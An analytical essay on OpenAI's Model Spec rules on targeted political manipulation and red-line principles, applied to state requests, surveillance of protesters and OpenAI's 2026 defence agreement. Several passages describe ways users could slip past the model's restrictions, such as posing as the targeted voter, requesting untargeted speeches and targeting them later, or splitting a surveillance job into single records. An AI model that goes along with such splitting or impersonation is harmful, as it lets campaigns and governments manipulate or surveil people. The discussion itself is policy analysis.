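The speech for Candidate X takes one side and tries to win votes, so persuasion alone doesn't break the rule. Even a fairly manipulative speech might not break it. For example, a speech could exaggerate the danger of war to frighten everyone who hears it. This wouldn't exploit any particular group's characteristics, because fear of war isn't limited to one group. The rule covers only targeted manipulation, though the model may have other reasons to avoid the exaggeration.

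It is less clear how much the second element adds. The letter to John and the posts for young adults are manipulative in the ordinary sense, since they play on people's insecurities and anxieties. But OpenAI also forbids the letter about abortion bans, which could consist entirely of honest arguments. In the British example, the model's stated reason for refusing is that the posts are "intended to influence a specific demographic group's political views", with no mention of the anxieties. OpenAI seems to regard aiming a persuasive political message at a chosen group as manipulative in itself.

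In one example, a 41-year-old father of two young daughters cares about how AI will shape the country. He is thinking of voting for Candidate X and wants to test his beliefs. Although he has asked for the persuasion himself and nobody is deceiving him, the model should tell him that it can't engage in tailored political persuasion. It can point him to information on AI policy and on matters that concern parents, then give the general arguments that supporters of Candidate Y make. A bare refusal would violate the Spec, as would an argument built around his interest in AI.

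OpenAI's reason is that if the model agreed, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A campaign worker could describe a typical swing voter in the first person, ask the model to change "my" mind and paste the answer into a letter. The model can't tell the worker from the father, so OpenAI prohibits some harmless persuasion to prevent the harmful kind.

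This makes information rather hard to distinguish from persuasion. Choosing facts because the reader has daughters is a kind of tailoring, and a well-chosen fact about school funding may persuade a parent more than an argument would. OpenAI apparently accepts that risk as long as the information is neutral.

The second element still matters for content that targets a group without pushing it in one direction. A leaflet could tell first-time voters how to register, or show students how the parties' policies on tuition fees compare. The model can write either leaflet because neither is designed to manipulate anyone's views. The views also have to be political, so the rule wouldn't cover a letter that played on John's insecurities to make him sell his boat.

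### Lawful campaigning that the model must refuse

Much of what the rule forbids is ordinary politics. In many countries a party may lawfully send pensioners a letter about pensions and students a letter about rent, each written to win its recipients' votes. The model should refuse to write either targeted letter. It could write a general letter covering both subjects, though that would probably win fewer votes.

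The rule doesn't mention the law, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a campaign is legal. A party therefore gains nothing by attaching a legal opinion that approves its campaign, and a government can't remove the restriction by changing electoral law. By contrast, the rule on information hazards covers "illicit" activities, and a legislature may be able to change what counts as illicit.

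The rule has no exception for governments. OpenAI applies it regardless of the topic and of which politician, party or campaign the content is about, and the text makes no distinction based on who is asking. An exception would be hard to apply because the model would have to check that it was dealing with a government, and it can't verify an official's identity any better than the father's.

One objection is that equal treatment favours whoever is already in power. A ruling party may have a friendly state broadcaster and a large paid staff, while its opponent has only a few volunteers, who would gain more from a tool that could write a different letter for every street. But a government also holds tax, school and health records on nearly everyone, and could use them to tailor messages far more precisely than volunteers could. The ban probably restricts a determined government more than its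 opponents, though that depends on how easily the government can get a less restricted model elsewhere.

### A vaccination leaflet

Suppose a health ministry wants a leaflet persuading people over 65 to get a flu vaccination. The leaflet targets a demographic group and is meant to change behaviour, but getting vaccinated is a health decision and, in most countries, not a political view. The model should therefore help, for example by explaining why flu is more dangerous at that age, what side effects to expect and where to book.

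The ministry then asks for a closing paragraph to remind older readers that the governing party bought the vaccine in time and that its opponents would have left them to die. That paragraph would use the readers' fear to influence their vote, so the model should leave it out and write the rest of the leaflet.

A third request is for a leaflet persuading parents of toddlers to support compulsory vaccination. The leaflet is still about health, but whether the state should require vaccination is a political question, like the question of abortion bans in OpenAI's example. The model should decline to tailor the argument to parents, though it could write a general article in favour of compulsory vaccination.

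OpenAI doesn't define "political", and in some countries attitudes to vaccines follow party lines so closely that even the flu leaflet might seem partisan. A reasonable test is which action the leaflet is meant to encourage. The model should help if the aim is to get readers to see a nurse, but the rule applies if the aim is to get them to support a policy or a party.

### Messages to discourage a minority from voting

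A ruling party expects to lose a close election if one ethnic minority turns out in large numbers. It asks for social media posts telling that minority that no party has ever done anything for them and that voting is a waste of time.

The model should refuse. The posts are aimed at specific people and are meant to change their opinion about whether voting is worthwhile, for the benefit of the party that wants them to stay at home. The model should refuse even if the complaint about neglect is true and the country's law allows people to discourage voting by expressing an opinion. OpenAI's red-line principle against eroding participation in civic processes also supports refusal.

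The party could instead ask for posts giving the minority the wrong date for the election. This would be worse, but it fits the wording of the rule less well, because someone who arrives at the polling station a day late still has the same political views. Spreading the false date would be an offence in many countries, and a separate root-level rule requires the model to refuse when a user or developer asks it to facilitate illicit behaviour. If the government had made spreading the false date legal, that rule would be harder to apply, and the red-line principle would be a more secure reason to refuse.

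### What the public wanted

For its August 2025 survey on the Spec, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, so the group was less representative of the world than the number of countries suggests.

Each participant reviewed five to twenty prompts on subjects where people's values differ and ranked four possible answers to each. They didn't read the Spec itself. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover a realistic range of opinions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied the fourth. Participants explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the prompts drew on several principles from the February 2025 Spec, including the rule against targeted political manipulation.

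OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around the limits on speech, including political content. In these cases, the participants may have disliked the rule, or GPT-5 Thinking may have applied it badly. OpenAI acknowledged that the rankings could vary with the model that produced them.

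OpenAI kept the ban on tailored political content. The text it published two months later still forbids targeted persuasion, and in the commentary OpenAI calls the restriction a cautious approach. In the survey report, OpenAI said its internal review had considered whether more permissive rules could enable manipulation on a mass scale. It added that the study measured what people wanted from particular answers, without asking them to consider wider effects such as "scaled targeted political persuasion". Proposed changes to higher-ranked rules were less likely to succeed, and this rule was in the top rank.

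That is a fair reason for not treating the survey as a vote. A participant may see nothing wrong with one letter written for one voter, and never have to consider a party sending a different letter to each of four million voters. But it also means that no survey of this kind could have given strong evidence against the ban. To find out whether the public supports the ban, OpenAI needs to ask people directly about the large-scale case.

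### Persuasion and the rule in practice

In its October 2025 commentary, OpenAI justifies the ban by citing its models' growing ability to persuade. That is a reason for caution about all political persuasion. It justifies singling out targeted content only if tailoring a message makes it more persuasive, and OpenAI gives no evidence in the commentary that it does. If models persuade people mainly through good arguments and patience, a speech for a general audience could be nearly as persuasive as a letter tailored to one person, and the ban would not address much of the danger.

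Older models didn't follow the rule reliably either. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, gpt-4.1 did relatively badly at avoiding political manipulation, though OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. These results are compatible, because a model that readily argues for any political position on request may also be too willing to target the argument at someone.

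### State messages to a general audience

The rule doesn't stop a government from using the model to write one-sided messages for the general public. Suppose a president postpones an election by two years, and his information ministry asks for an article arguing that the delay will keep the country safe. The ministry doesn't name a group or ask the model to exploit a group's characteristics. The rule allows the article for the same reason it allows the speech for Candidate X. The objectivity principle doesn't prevent it either, because an explicit request can override that principle.

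The example about Indian voters doesn't close this gap. If the voters of an entire country count as a demographic group, a ministry that asks how to change its own voters' minds is asking for targeted manipulation. But the speech for Candidate X is also meant for voters, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats the two requests differently. The reason may be that the speech's author names no audience, or that the Indian request is for a strategy and not a text. In either case, the ministry can get its article by asking for the text without saying who should read it.

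A patient government could use the same method to target particular groups. It could ask for a general speech on each of ten subjects, including pensions, student rents and the price of diesel, without mentioning an audience. It could then use an advertising platform to show the pensions speech to pensioners and the diesel speech to farmers. The speeches would be less tailored than messages written for each group, but the model couldn't detect the targeting from the requests.

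OpenAI accepts that the model can't deal with this kind of misuse on its own. It writes in the October 2025 text that some violations of its usage policies are hard to address through the model's behaviour, because they depend on what people do with the content afterwards.

### What the usage policies add

According to the commentary on the manipulation rule in October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including "the generation of political messaging at scale". This prohibition covers content that the rule permits. The model should write a speech for Candidate X when a user asks for one, but Candidate X's campaign would break OpenAI's terms by using the model to produce its speeches. A ruling party would also break the usage policies if it ordered the ten speeches for an election.

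The word "campaigning" is hard to apply to governments. A ruling party that asks for election posters is clearly campaigning. A ministry that defends a postponed election in a newspaper article might be too, but it could also call the article public information, which every government produces. OpenAI's summary of its policies doesn't settle whether such an article counts as campaigning.

These policies became more important in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that OpenAI would no longer test its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. It would instead rely on its terms of use, which restrict campaigning and lobbying. The change leaves OpenAI to find much of the misuse after it has started, when it has to notice a pattern across many conversations that may each look harmless.

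OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Some AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a website of copied and misattributed academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good, and attempts to hide where the operators came from. OpenAI banned the accounts. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

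An index of that kind could be meant for any reader, so the manipulation rule might never have led the model to refuse. OpenAI was able to act because it looked at the whole operation and who was behind it. But OpenAI defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. A ministry that publishes its article under its own name, and openly wants readers to accept the postponed election, doesn't fit that definition. To stop the ministry, OpenAI would have to decide that it was campaigning.

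## Lawful government requests and the red-line principles

Governments may want help with surveillance as well as persuasion, and the rule on political manipulation doesn't cover surveillance. The Model Spec deals with it mainly through the red-line principles in its overview, which contain no exception for lawful requests.

### The commitments that matter to states

In the October 2025 text, OpenAI applies these commitments to every deployment of its models, so they cover a police force or an army as much as a bakery:

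- Nobody should use the models to facilitate critical or high-severity harms. The examples include genocide, war crimes, torture, forced labour, persecution and mass surveillance.
- OpenAI will not allow anyone to use the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes.
- OpenAI will safeguard people's privacy "in their interactions with AI".

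States commit many of these harms, often under their own laws. If a parliament legalised the torture of terrorism suspects, an interrogator could lawfully ask a model to plan the sessions, but the request would still cross a red line. International law defines war crimes and genocide, and one country's legislature can't rewrite those definitions. Mass surveillance has no settled definition in international law, and OpenAI doesn't define it in the principles.

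The privacy commitment protects what a user tells ChatGPT. If a tax office uploads a woman's bank records, the commitment doesn't clearly protect her, because she isn't interacting with AI. The root-level rule on privacy matters more to her.

The red-line principles most likely date from September 2025 and were in place by 27 October 2025. OpenAI had therefore published its commitment on mass surveillance at least four months before it signed a US military contract that raised the same issue. Neither OpenAI's later release notes nor thezvi's comparison of the October 2026 text records a change to the principles.

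### Commitments by OpenAI or instructions to the model

The red-line principles are primarily promises about what OpenAI will do. They appear in the overview for human readers, outside the direct instructions to the model. Their wording is consistent with this, since "we will not allow our models to be used" describes a company's decision about its customers. In March 2026, OpenAI cited the principles as an example of public commitments that extend to "training intent and deployment constraints".

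A promise of this kind can cover harms that aren't visible in any single answer. Suppose a border agency uses a model to translate thousands of travellers' forms, then detains every traveller who belongs to one religion. Each translation is harmless, so the model follows its instructions. OpenAI would still break its commitment on persecution if it learned of the detentions and kept serving the agency.

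The red-line principles apply to the model through the rule on applicable law, which is a direct instruction. Under the October 2025 wording, the model operates within legal constraints "consistent with" the principles and will refuse requests when necessary to uphold them. OpenAI also tells the model never to refuse unless the chain of command requires it, so without the reference to the principles, the model would need another rule before it could refuse a surveillance request.

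The refusal clause makes more sense if it covers both laws that require crossing a red line and laws that merely permit it. It might instead apply only when the law and a red line conflict, for example when a statute orders AI companies to help with surveillance. But then the model would have no instruction to refuse if the law merely permitted the same surveillance, which would be a strange result.

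Even on this reading, the instruction has only system-level authority. OpenAI could use a system message to switch off the refusal clause for one customer, and the model should obey. Doing so to permit mass surveillance would break the public commitment, but the model's instructions alone wouldn't prevent it, whereas a root-level rule would.

### Which root-level rules carry them out

Several root-level rules serve the red-line principles, though they leave gaps that a government could use:

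| Commitment | Root-level rules that help | What they may not cover |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution | Hateful content, privacy, illicit behaviour | Routine administrative work under a discriminatory law |
| No mass surveillance | Privacy | Analysis of records that an agency supplies |
| No exclusion | Hateful content | Exclusion of people for their opinions |
| No manipulation | Targeted political manipulation | One-sided messages to the general public |
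| No erosion of civic participation | Targeted political manipulation | Intimidation that involves no persuasion |

The rule against hateful content covers propaganda for persecution. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for reasons to put Christians into camps. The model should refuse to promote interning people for their religion, race or identity, but can offer to explain the history of such persecution. The same rule would apply if a government ministry asked for a pamphlet supporting the camps.

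The ministry could instead request a routine document with no hateful language, such as a timetable for delivering blankets to twelve sites. If a statute authorises the camps, the rule against facilitating illicit behaviour is also hard to apply, because OpenAI doesn't define "illicit". The model's clearest reason to refuse is then the commitment on persecution, provided it has enough information to recognise that the sites are camps.

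The rule on exclusion has a similar gap. OpenAI wants the model to leave "no white people" out of an ad for a flatmate but to write an ad that rules out parents, because parents aren't a protected group. The rule would apply to a housing office that rejected applicants for their race, but it might not apply to one that rejected everybody who had signed a petition, since the rule's examples of protected groups don't include people with a particular political opinion. The red-line commitment against targeted exclusion seems to cover both cases.

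None of the rules on restricted content specifically addresses surveillance. The privacy rule comes closest, but it limits which information the model provides about people, whereas surveillance may require the model only to organise information that a government already has.

### A police file on everyone at a protest

Suppose 6,000 people march peacefully against a new dam. A statute authorises the police to profile everyone who attends a protest, and a police agency has phone-location records and the marchers' registration forms. It asks a model on the API to do three jobs:

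1. Merge the records into one table of names, phone numbers and arrival times.
2. Search the web and add each person's home address and political memberships.
3. Score how likely each person is to protest again.

The law rule gives the model no reason to refuse, because the statute authorises the profiling. A court might later find the statute unconstitutional, but the model can't settle that. The law rule doesn't oblige the model to help either, because the statute allows the police to build a file but doesn't require OpenAI to assist them.

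Under the privacy rule, the model should decline to search the web for the marchers' addresses. It must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information, even if the information is available somewhere online, and OpenAI includes no exception for the police. OpenAI also writes that its policies on restricted and sensitive content have no "good cause" exception, so this holds even if the agency sees a valid statute as an excellent cause.

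Merging the agency's own records is harder to judge. OpenAI lets the model transform or analyse restricted content that the user has supplied. In its example, the model should turn a user's uploaded directory of former pupils into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The agency's first job, merging its own records, looks much the same.

OpenAI justifies this exception by arguing that someone who already has the content gains little from a new format, and that many other tools could reformat it. This is true of the school directory but much less true of the police records. A phone's location and a registration form may each reveal little, but the merged table shows the agency who marched, when they arrived and how to find them.

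The exception overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content, and the model should still follow any other policy that forbids the material. This limit helps the marchers, because the exception doesn't permit the table if the red-line principles forbid it.

The scores probably fall outside the exception anyway. Under the exception, the model should output only material drawn from the user's own input, and a prediction about a person's future politics adds new information. Under the privacy rule, whether information is sensitive also depends partly on context, and a police list of likely dissidents is a highly sensitive one.

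The remaining question is whether the file counts as mass surveillance. The term could mean continuous monitoring of a whole population, such as through a national network of cameras, and one file about one march wouldn't meet that definition. But the term could also mean collecting information about many people without suspecting any of them individually. The file would then qualify, because the police's only reason to list these 6,000 people is that they marched.

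The second reading fits the rest of the principles better. People who expect the police to keep a file on them may stay home from the next march, which erodes participation in civic life. However, OpenAI may have meant "civic processes" to cover only things like voting. If marchers later lose their jobs because of the file, the file may also contribute to persecution. The model would have good grounds to refuse all three tasks.

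This interpretation goes further than the text, which establishes only that the statute doesn't entitle the agency to the model's help and that the model shouldn't collect the addresses. Whether the model must also refuse to merge the records depends on a term OpenAI hasn't defined.

Nothing in the red-line principles suggests that the model should refuse to help with a narrower investigation, where the police suspect one person of a particular crime. For example, police looking for a man in a red coat who set fire to a car might upload an hour of footage and ask when he appears.

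The agency could also hide the scale of its project by submitting one marcher's records at a time without mentioning the protest. The model might then treat each request as ordinary clerical work. OpenAI would have to find the pattern through its own monitoring, and its commitment would require it to act on what it found.

### The agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI faced this problem in practice in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that those purposes included mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions.

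Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog, says no US company had received that designation before. Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle a few hours later. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

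OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains the agreement, which covers classified work, and reproduces the clauses the company considers relevant. OpenAI lists three limits on its work for the department: no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system. OpenAI also calls these limits red lines, but they are separate from the Model Spec's red-line principles and narrower in some respects.

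Under the contract, the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but left open how much constrained monitoring would be acceptable.

On 2 March, OpenAI published two additional clauses. The first prohibits the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the second, the department accepts that this prohibition covers deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

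The published clauses compare with the October 2025 Spec as follows:

| Subject | Model Spec | Agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Legality alone doesn't require the model to help | The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, within stated limits |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of anyone | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals |
| Private information | The model refuses requests for it, apart from transformations of supplied data | Intelligence work must comply with named US laws and have a defined foreign intelligence purpose where directives require it |
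| Weapons | No help with war crimes or with creating cyber, biological or nuclear weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Decisions about people | No targeted or scaled exclusion | No high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities |
| Domestic policing | No special rule | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military involvement in law enforcement, and other laws permit |
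| Persecution and civic participation | No use for either persecution or eroding participation | No clause that names them |

The contract's published ban on surveillance protects Americans, while the Spec's commitment against mass surveillance protects people of any nationality. If an intelligence unit asked for a file on every marcher at a protest in another country, the ban wouldn't apply, though the other clauses on intelligence work might. The Spec's commitment would still apply, because OpenAI made it for all deployments.

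Like OpenAI's usage policies, the contract sets out what a customer may do, so the model can still refuse a request that the contract permits. OpenAI kept full discretion over its "safety stack" (the training, filters and other safeguards around the model) and said it wasn't providing models with their guardrails off. The phrase "all lawful purposes" therefore doesn't show that the model must help with every lawful purpose.

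### Criticisms of the deal and OpenAI's replies

Much of the criticism concerned surveillance that American law allows. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said the original wording left legitimate questions about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. He thought the March additions addressed those questions, but he also said people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies.

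Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* described another problem with the additions. A ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance of Americans may not cover information about them that the department collects incidentally. For example, an analyst searching purchased phone location data for one foreign suspect could process the movements of a million Americans without meaning to track any of them.

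The first new clause is also ambiguous because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the department must avoid only surveillance those laws already forbid. The next clause makes this reading less likely. It expressly covers purchased data, and the government regards some uses of such data as lawful, so there would have been little reason to add that clause if the ban reached only illegal surveillance.

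OpenAI replies that its safety stack, the contract and existing law together make mass surveillance of Americans impossible under the deal. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on the military's own devices, so it can check how the department uses them and update its filters. OpenAI staff with security clearances are also involved. OpenAI argues that cloud deployment also rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on the weapon itself. If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

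These safeguards are more useful than a written promise alone, but outsiders can't easily check them. TechRadar also quotes Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who said that layers of opacity would make it much harder for people to understand what military AI does in war. She expected ordinary people and civilians in conflict zones to lose the most. Many of those civilians would be foreigners, whom the surveillance ban doesn't protect.

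OpenAI also addressed what happens if the government changes the law. It says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes can't loosen the limits. This would be an important protection, because the department couldn't use OpenAI's models for a new form of surveillance even if Congress legalised it.

The published wording supports this reply better for weapons than for surveillance. The directive on autonomous weapons appears with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. The surveillance laws appear only with their years of enactment, as in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and people normally use such a title for the act with all its later amendments. "Applicable law" would also ordinarily mean the law in force when the department uses the system. Another part of the contract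 may specify more clearly which version of the laws applies.

The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use OpenAI's services, but neither of the two clauses in OpenAI's update includes this promise. OpenAI wrote that serving these agencies would require a new agreement. In the version of Altman's post that Townhall quotes, it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". OpenAI would have to consent to either, though a modification sounds like a smaller step.

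Altman conceded to critics that the deal "looked opportunistic", and said he had been trying to prevent a worse outcome. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages that week only raised more questions about how willing it was to do the federal government's bidding. Townhall reports that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. This shows that people inside the industry doubted whether legality was an adequate limit, though it doesn't prove that the department has misused the models.

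### The case for treating legality as enough

Some people think a company has no business refusing an elected government that acts within the law. OpenAI has made part of this argument itself. Besides not wanting to adjudicate morality, it wrote in its post about the military agreement that AI development needs deep collaboration with the democratic process. A full version of the argument might go like this:

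1. People disagree about what a state may do with AI, and somebody has to decide.
2. An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company, because voters can remove it and courts can check it.
3. The law records what that government has decided.
4. A company that refuses a lawful request puts its own judgement in place of the decision.
5. Therefore, a model should help with every lawful government request.

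The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is strong in a working democracy, since nobody elected OpenAI's executives and they have investors to satisfy. But it gives no support to a government that doesn't hold free elections, and "applicable law" includes that government's statutes too. The second premise is also weak when a government watches foreigners, who can't vote it out.

The third premise assumes that lawmakers have considered the matter, and often they haven't. Following 6,000 marchers once took many police officers, so a legislature might never have thought to forbid it. If a model makes the job easy, the old law still permits it, but only because nobody foresaw the change. Brown's worry about new kinds of legal surveillance is of this sort, but it doesn't apply to the dam protest, where parliament debated the power and granted it.

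The fourth premise treats refusal as a veto, but if a printer declines to print a government leaflet, the government can go to another printer, and any law behind the leaflet remains in force. The police could still build their file with their own staff or another company's model. Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the Department of War without a supplier, because Hegseth announced the agreement in principle with OpenAI on the day he declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A refusal would be closer to a veto if only one company had a model that could do the work, which may become a more serious concern as governments depend more on a few AI companies.

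Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a company can lack the right to overrule a government without having a duty to work for it. A government that thinks the help is essential can pass a law requiring it, which at least exposes the demand to public debate and a court challenge.

A larger problem is that governments write the law, so they can change a legal standard when it restricts them. In the dam example, the ruling party wanted a file on its critics and passed a statute that allowed one. If legality were enough, passing that statute would have met the only condition for the model's help.

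A defender can answer that voters and judges are there to correct bad statutes. This is often right, and it is a good reason to presume that a democracy's lawful requests are acceptable. But the file may weaken these democratic checks by discouraging people from marching, belonging to opposition groups or bringing lawsuits.

OpenAI says its contract applies the law as it stood on the date of signing, which would be a partial solution. It would stop a government from expanding its access by passing new statutes. It wouldn't help if a bad statute was already in force, and it would protect people only from customers with such a contract.

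The defender still has a fair point that an unelected firm that approves or rejects government requests one by one would have a lot of power and might use it for its own benefit. Brown distrusted AI labs as well as intelligence agencies. A short, published list of forbidden uses reduces this danger because everyone can read it in advance. But if the list contains undefined terms, the company regains much of its discretion by deciding what they mean. OpenAI could reduce that discretion by defining "mass surveillance".

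To test legitimacy, a model would have to look beyond the statute and consider whether the government won a fair election, whether courts can strike the statute down, and whether the marchers can discover and challenge their files. The same statute might then lead to different answers in two countries. The test would also be hard to apply, because a model might misjudge a country's politics or believe a false account of them. thezvi contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec with the emphasis on character and virtue in the Claude Constitution, Anthropic's equivalent document, and thinks the October 2026 rewrite probably widened the difference. An approach based on character leaves a model more room to weigh legitimacy for itself. OpenAI's chain of command has no rank for governments, legitimate or otherwise, and its procedure for resolving conflicts doesn't involve judging how a government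 came to power.

### Law as a sufficient condition

The lawful campaign letter to one demographic group shows that, under the October 2025 text, the model shouldn't help with every lawful request. The marchers' home addresses are a second example, which directly involves state power. A statute authorises the police to collect the addresses, but a root-level rule prohibits the model from providing them.

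The merged table is a weaker counterexample, because it depends on what counts as mass surveillance and on a system-level clause that OpenAI could switch off. But it matters more for a government with large databases of its own, which needs a model to read the records it already has rather than to find people's addresses.

The military agreement doesn't allow every lawful use either, despite the phrase "all lawful purposes". Since March 2026 it has prohibited deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, including tracking that the law may allow. For people in other countries, the published clauses add much less to what US law requires. Their protection depends mainly on whether OpenAI applies the Spec's red-line principles to its classified work, which its promise about "all deployments" covers.
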